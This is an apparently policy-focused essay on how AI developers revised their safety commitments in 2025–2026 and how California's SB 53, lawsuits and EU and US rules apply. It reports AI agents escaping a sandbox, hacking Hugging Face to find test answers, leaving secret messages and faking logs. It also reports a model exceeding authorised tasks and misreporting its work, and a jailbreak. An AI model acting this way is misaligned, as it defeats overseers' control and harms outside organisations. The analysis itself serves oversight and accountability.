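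Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, dating from September 2023, December 2023 and May 2024. South Korea's Naver published one later in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 followed in early 2025, close to the deadline, and xAI had only a draft by then. All ten appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, along with Magic, which was not among the original 16 signatories. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with such policies, which suggests that at least five of the original signatories still had none in early 2026. The pledge carried no penalty for missing the deadline.

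The leading companies' frameworks contain thresholds, but most are descriptions that the company has to interpret. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. Under Anthropic's early policy, a model stayed at the second safety level if its instructions for biological weapons were unreliable or no more detailed than a web search. It reached the third if it could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge, as Infobae explains. Outsiders seldom see all the test results, and even if they did, they might disagree with the company about what counts as significant.

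The Seoul text lets companies revise their approaches, and this freedom covers even its strongest clause, the promise not to develop or deploy a model that stays too dangerous. A company can therefore drop that promise without clearly violating the commitments, as long as it publishes its reasons.

### How the promises changed

In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its voluntary commitment to pause AI training. Its old policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to "temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 commits the company to delay development if its leaders judge both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

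Anthropic argues in its new policy that a pause by one developer while others continued without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe", as quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*. It also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Its promise therefore depends on law, because the company was saying that it could not justify restraining itself voluntarily until a government restrained its competitors too.

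*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many close observers considered the change a broken commitment. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything, and expected Anthropic to make an effort only where it would not interfere much with business. They also asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. Anthropic's defenders can reply that it announced the change and gave its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. The change was therefore not secret, but people relied on the old promise because it was supposed to hold even when competition made it hard to keep.

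In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced a strong promise about when it would pause development with commitments to publish risk reports, have outsiders review some of them, and keep a public list of safety goals. The new commitments are easier to verify, since readers can check whether a report has appeared more easily than they could tell whether a pause was due.

A smaller revision in 2025 is in some ways more worrying because it came just before a safeguard took effect. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its third level of security had to stop from stealing a model. Eight days later, it released the first model protected at that level. A company is only loosely bound by a requirement it can amend the week before meeting it, even if the narrower standard was more realistic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version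 3.4 by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0.

OpenAI's changes were more mixed. The first version of its Preparedness Framework barred further development of any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. The April 2025 revision requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks before a model with High capabilities is released, and also during development for a model with Critical capabilities. It also dropped persuasion from the risks the framework covers, leaving it to rules about how people may use the company's products. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, after an earlier revision in February.

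OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made their promises depend on what competitors do. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to confirm that the danger had changed and to announce any adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

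Conditional promises are a reasonable response to the prisoner's dilemma, since a company that can match its rivals' precautions doesn't have to fear being the only one to take them. But a single careless developer can release all the careful ones from their promises, and each careful company decides for itself when that has happened. A shared standard would at least give them the same test for deciding. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

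### OpenAI's two pauses

The best evidence that a voluntary promise has changed a developer's conduct is still the week Anthropic spent testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Staff had raised their concern in private, so the public wasn't watching, and no law required the tests. But Anthropic's scaling policy required it to weaken the model or postpone the release if it couldn't immediately add the safeguards for a more dangerous model. In 2026 developers accepted much longer delays, but under much more pressure.

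After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, and restarted them as it secured each one. It later halted reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also paused its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

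EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman connected the pause to a commitment to intervene if the models' abilities outpaced the company's safety work. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it then began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. Its framework required safeguards during the development of such a model, so the threshold apparently affected what the company did, which gives Altman's explanation some support.

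However, the first stoppages came before that decision and covered other models too. The breach explains them better than the framework does, because OpenAI had just learned that its own research could damage another company and had reason to stop even without a promise. Staff were also pressing for a way to slow down, though not for an immediate slowdown, in the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

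OpenAI went ahead with the August pause while Anthropic maintained that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic's argument for dropping its own commitment might have led us to expect that competition would prevent such a pause. This doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about long pauses, because a company may be able to pause alone for two weeks but not for six months.

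The second pause began on 20 September, after an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring model detected the problem, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models because an assumption in its safety case, the written argument that a run was safe, was false. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

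This pause also began with an incident, but OpenAI's procedures led to the decision to stop. The escape did far less damage than the breach at Hugging Face, and a company without monitoring might never have noticed it. OpenAI had also had staff write down what had to be true for training to be safe, which gave it a clear reason to stop. But public pressure was at its height, less than two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Either the procedures or the pressure might have been enough, so their effects can't be separated here.

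### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor was, and it tended to go beyond the tasks they had authorised. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

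That bar doesn't appear to have come from OpenAI's framework, the company's best-known public promise. After its 2025 revision, the framework tracked three categories (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself), none of which covers dishonesty about completed work. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI had internal standards and applied them, but it's weak evidence that published thresholds bind the company.

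OpenAI faced unusually strong legal and political pressure that week. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI in June, was asking a court to block new models that lacked outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Another incident after a release could have been disastrous for the company in both court and the Senate. OpenAI responded to Florida by offering to work with states on industry-wide rules, which would also keep it from being the only company restricted.

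OpenAI faced commercial pressure both to release the model and to shelve it. The cancellation was embarrassing because Anthropic launched a competing model the same day and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, OpenAI expected to reuse the shelved model's base, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. That seems the best explanation, since customers who give an agent access to their files have a practical reason to avoid one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Shelving the model let OpenAI protect both its customers and itself, with a delay of roughly a month.

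In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's new safety requirements slow down releases. GPT-6.1 Astra did not show whether they would also stop a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous mainly to other people, which would be a harder test.

### Anthropic's delay

In November, Anthropic decided to postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from that month to January. Amodei said no safety incident at the company had prompted this. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays costly. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

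The delay seems at odds with the company's argument in February that a lone pause could make the world less safe. In August it still saw no need to slow down. By September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since around the summer and that companies had to give safety work time to catch up. The essay was a kind of promise, though it didn't specify when or by how much to slow down, and after publishing it he would have found it awkward to begin training an even larger model on schedule.

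Anthropic's market position had also changed. thezvi judged in September that Anthropic had a clear lead among the most capable models, and OpenAI had already slowed down. In the commitment problem's terms, *g* had fallen, because a company ahead of a slower rival gives up less by waiting. The delay also fits the narrower commitment in version 3.0, which applies when Anthropic leads and the risk is significant, and a commitment of this kind is most likely to hold when the company loses least by keeping it.

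Perhaps no incident directly prompted the delay, but many had occurred. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta and Google later disclosed similar break-ins by their models. Part of the extra work also serves Anthropic's interests. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, and the new computing systems it was setting up should make its models harder to steal.

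Fear of regulation is a less convincing explanation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks Congress for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast companies may use new models to build their successors. He could be trying to shape a law he considers inevitable, but he is asking for more than the White House accord requires. The law he wants would also make rivals accept delays that Anthropic has so far accepted alone.

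Sceptics suggested a simpler motive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists one reading of the September essay as Amodei marketing Anthropic before its shares went on sale. The delay came 11 days after the shares began trading, so it can't have helped to sell them at the offering. It could still have helped the company's reputation, and the share price rose that day. The most plausible explanation for the delay combines Amodei's stated worries, months of public alarm and a commercial lead that gave Anthropic less to lose by waiting, while an earlier written promise seems to have contributed least.

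The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). About 95 percent of the delay disappears, largely because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The same group expects a second measure to have a larger effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making AI more capable. The forecasters estimate that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence,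 but they use the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result isn't independent confirmation. Researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the effect of any waiting period. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

A delay can be evidence that a developer is careful, even if it does little for safety, because the developer gives something up by waiting. Amodei points out that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose much of its lead in six weeks. But almost any developer, careful or not, would have welcomed the improved security and favourable publicity, which makes the delay weaker evidence of care. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by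 January, a judgement that Anthropic alone will make. An extension would be a greater sacrifice, particularly if OpenAI had caught up by then.

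## What frontier AI statutes have required and enforced so far

No statute required Anthropic's training delay, so Anthropic alone decides when it ends. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, gives developers less freedom over some of their other promises. It requires the largest developers to write a safety framework, publish it and "comply with" it. A company that ignores its own framework therefore risks a penalty as well as bad publicity.

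### How a company's policy becomes a legal duty

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
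|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Report with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incident | Tell the state within 15 days | Tell the state within 15 days |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours |
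| Risks from the company's own use of its models | No duty | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Maximum fine | None under this law | $1 million per violation |

The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

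Companies can still change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. This seems to let a company loosen a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that binds it. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, for instance, is separate from its scaling policy.

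Employees may be the most likely to notice a breach. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

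These rules don't protect disclosures to journalists or the public, so they would not have covered a public warning like Jacob Coxon's. The public will also see little of what companies tell the state. SB 53 exempts incident reports and risk summaries from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, will publish only anonymised totals once a year from January 2027. These limits protect security details and trade secrets, but they leave voters and customers with less information to react to.

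### What the fine leaves out

The maximum fine of $1 million is small compared with a large developer's revenue. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 18 hours, and one with $50 billion does so in about ten and a half minutes.

If the $50 billion company's framework required it to hold back a new model for two weeks, and the model would add 5 percent to its annual revenue, waiting would cost about $96 million in sales. Even if the attorney general were certain to discover the breach and win the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, the company would be about $95 million better off for breaking its promise. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might find several in one release, but it would have to find about 96 to cancel the gain.

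Breaking the law could cost a company far more than the fine, though. An investigation could force it to hand over internal documents, which other plaintiffs could use. Banks and hospitals might hesitate to buy from a supplier that a court had found in breach of a safety law. And if a ruling lowered the value of a $500 billion company by 0.1 percent, its shareholders would lose $500 million, or 500 times the maximum fine.

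Most of the deterrent is therefore the political and commercial loss that a legal finding causes, much as Bradley and Morrison describe for presidents. But this deterrent depends on someone bringing a case, and only the attorney general can sue for the fine. SB 53 also fines the company, not the executives who make the decision. Under this law, the head of an AI company does not have the fear of personal prosecution felt by the CIA officers who stopped their interrogations in 2005.

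### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the reporting rule

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated set of computers, while the company was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The sandbox's only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Around 700 agents took part. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

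SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: an injury or death after someone gains access to model weights, an injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

Only the fourth kind, deception by a model, could have applied. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the breach with each part of that definition. The table adds evidence that came out later.

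| Statutory wording | For coverage | Against coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | A model that tries every available way to finish a task isn't necessarily deceiving anyone |
| It does so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | The test measured hacking inside a sandbox and was not designed to elicit deception | The models were in an evaluation, with their safety filters off |
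| It does so in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | The models attacked an outside company without human direction and evaded OpenAI's control | The breach was a long way from 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |

All three parts must apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the third would be the hardest to satisfy and that the law arguably did not require a report. KQED goes further and says the law expressly excludes safety evaluations of this kind, but the exception covers only evaluations designed to produce the deceptive behaviour.

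The state took the narrower view of the law. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Outside investigators reported the evidence about faked logs later that month. That evidence strengthens the case on deception but doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. The state's reading therefore remains defensible, though no court has ruled on it.

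Arnold and Llerena point out that the rule is circular. Officials often need details of an incident to tell whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, but a developer has to supply those details only if the incident already meets the definition. The developer is also the first to judge whether it does. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

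A mandatory report would not have revealed much anyway. It has to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. OpenAI published far more, but because it did so voluntarily, it could also set the limits of the disclosure. The outside investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

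New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would not have closed the gap because, according to Arnold and Llerena, they use the same definition of a critical safety incident. One version of New York's bill, published by the State Senate, had a broader definition. It covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Officials would have found it much harder to exclude the Hugging Face breach under that wording.

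### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, and an annual audit might not have found the flaw in the sandbox. But auditors would have had a legal right to look, whereas OpenAI chose which outsiders to let in and what they could study.

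OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 21 August 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls.

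An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought the monitoring rules OpenAI wanted from California might also protect its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. OpenAI was already building the monitoring it wanted the law to require, which fits that suspicion. The request, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, did not mention any new duty to tell the state what the monitoring found. Still, the proposal would address a real weakness. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who often criticises OpenAI, welcomed its acknowledgement that a model can be dangerous before release.

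Newsom changed his position too. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including some he had vetoed two years earlier. The recommendations, which he published on 18 November, would widen the range of incidents that companies must report and shorten the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours. They would also give whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The state could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous model, and could limit the use of AI to design its successors.

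The state would also set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). That would end SB 53's reliance on standards companies write for themselves.

The panel behind the recommendations suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. One panel member, Gillian Hadfield, had earlier proposed licensed private regulators. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A state-assigned auditor would have less to lose by publishing bad news.

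California already has some of the necessary laws. In 2026, Newsom signed two bills that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. The rest requires new bills, which legislators can't introduce until 7 December. Much of the decision will fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who does not have to follow Newsom's recommendations.

### Whether OpenAI broke its own framework

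SB 53's duty to follow a published framework had already caused a dispute in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

OpenAI denied breaking the law, Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). It argued that the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that it had no definitive test for such autonomy and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it published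 with the model.

That defence exposes a weakness in SB 53, which sets no rule for resolving ambiguity in a developer's framework. A developer that writes a vague framework can choose the convenient reading when a release is due. But courts often interpret vague documents, and a judge might refuse to let a company rely on an explanation that it published only with the product. A ruling either way would show how far the duty to comply binds developers. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* also objects that the companies write the standards they are graded against, which a court could not change.

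The breach at Hugging Face raised the same issue. OpenAI's framework defines a model as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The company promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several experts interviewed for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) thought the models had crossed that line. But Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project acknowledged that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for argument, since the flaws used in July might not have been severe enough.

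SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, although Fortune described OpenAI's framework as voluntary. A violation would therefore depend on when the models became Critical and whether OpenAI kept developing them before specifying safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. After the breach it paused some of its training, and in August it decided that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold.

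If the state read SB 53 correctly, the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, so the state had no reporting violation to enforce. Legislators would have to change the rule to require reports of such events. The duty to follow a framework, however, does cover what OpenAI allegedly did. If these allegations are true, OpenAI broke the law, and a penalty is the obvious remedy. If they are true and the attorney general never acts, the law will have gone unenforced, and rewriting it would do little good.

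No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so the lack of public penalties doesn't prove neglect. Attorney General Rob Bonta was still building an AI accountability programme that month, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Enforcement also depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions, as Americans for Responsible Innovation warned before the law took effect.

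Bonta sued OpenAI even though California also had a financial reason to hesitate. The state's AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Lawsuits under older laws

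On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. His two claims rest on older laws that apply to every business. He alleges unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports allegations of misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but mentions no claim under SB 53.

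The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. For a company of OpenAI's size, such an order could matter much more than a $1 million fine.

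The suit also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted eighty incidents, but $2.5 billion if it counted a violation for each of a million people who saw a misleading statement.

Bonta's investigation has produced information that SB 53 did not. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling and of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer has the same problem, that the suit singles it out, and that it is cooperating. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging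 Face Hack* (2026) lists the steps OpenAI says it has taken since July, including stronger safeguards and the publication of technical and independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Other states have acted without a frontier AI statute. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena. Developers can therefore still face legal risk when one AI law has a gap. But general laws work slowly and mostly after the harm, and they don't specify in advance what a company must monitor or report.

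Public Citizen and other nonprofits sought a much stronger remedy on 12 November, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

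Private groups can't sue for SB 53's fines, so they sued under another law, which generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property. They are also asking a judge to halt an entire line of research that California and federal legislators have chosen not to ban. The suit seems unlikely to win that order, but it could force the companies to defend their public warnings and their conduct together.

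### The European Union's larger fines

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators powers that California's officials lack. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. They include a requirement that frontier developers adopt a safety policy. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

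For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. In the earlier example of a company gaining $96 million by releasing a model two weeks early, a $1.5 billion fine would deter the company if the chance of paying it exceeded about 6.4 percent. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would not deter it even if payment were certain.

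European legislators can also loosen their own commitments. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps employers choose job applicants, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until the new dates, companies have no legal duty to follow these rules and regulators have no duty to enforce them. The delay leaves the rules for general-purpose models in force.

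The Commission may soon use its new powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, after both companies' agents escaped from tests. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation is not a finding that either company broke the law, and no fine has followed so far.

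According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover this kind of testing because it exempts research. California has a similar difficulty with SB 53, since in both places the harm came from testing inside the company before release. If the Commission accepts the argument, the Act's fines won't apply to such testing, and Europe, like California, will have to amend its law.

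## Whether the US government kept its 2026 promise not to license AI models

In 2026 the Trump administration promised AI developers, in an executive order, that they would not need its permission to release a model. Executive orders are easy for a president to revoke, as Trump had already shown. On his first day back in office he revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety in a general order cancelling Biden's policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

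The administration got rid of an agency rule almost as easily. Biden's Commerce Department placed export controls on model weights in January 2025. That May, Trump's officials announced they would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. They also adopted a policy of not enforcing it.

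A promise not to license models looked safe at first because the president did not seem to want to break it. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Officials now had something to gain from controlling who could use such models.

### What the order of 2 June promised

Trump was due to sign the new order on 21 May but postponed it that day because he did not support "certain aspects", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Officials had proposed that the government could review a model for 90 days before release. The signed version cut this to 30, according to Fenwick's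 *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. If those reports are right, a few well-placed people restrained the president quickly and without relying on the law.

Section 3 of order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. Fenwick points out that the total delay could exceed 30 days, since public release usually comes after the partners get access.

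The promise comes at the end of section 3 of the order: "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new AI models. The clause doesn't forbid licensing, and because it covers only section 3, it doesn't affect powers that officials hold under other laws. Section 5 leaves those powers intact and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. Trump could have ordered the Commerce Department not to use its export powers on AI models, but he didn't. In the commitment problem, the legal loss *L* from breaking the promise was therefore zero from the day he signed the order.

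### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around its safeguards, that got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had roughly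 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

The letter did not restrict Americans, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

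On 26 June Lutnick eased the controls by letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

### The export law behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice that imposes an export licence requirement on one named party without issuing a general rule. Commerce had regularly sent such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one to restrict access to an AI model.

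Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cited two sources of authority. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

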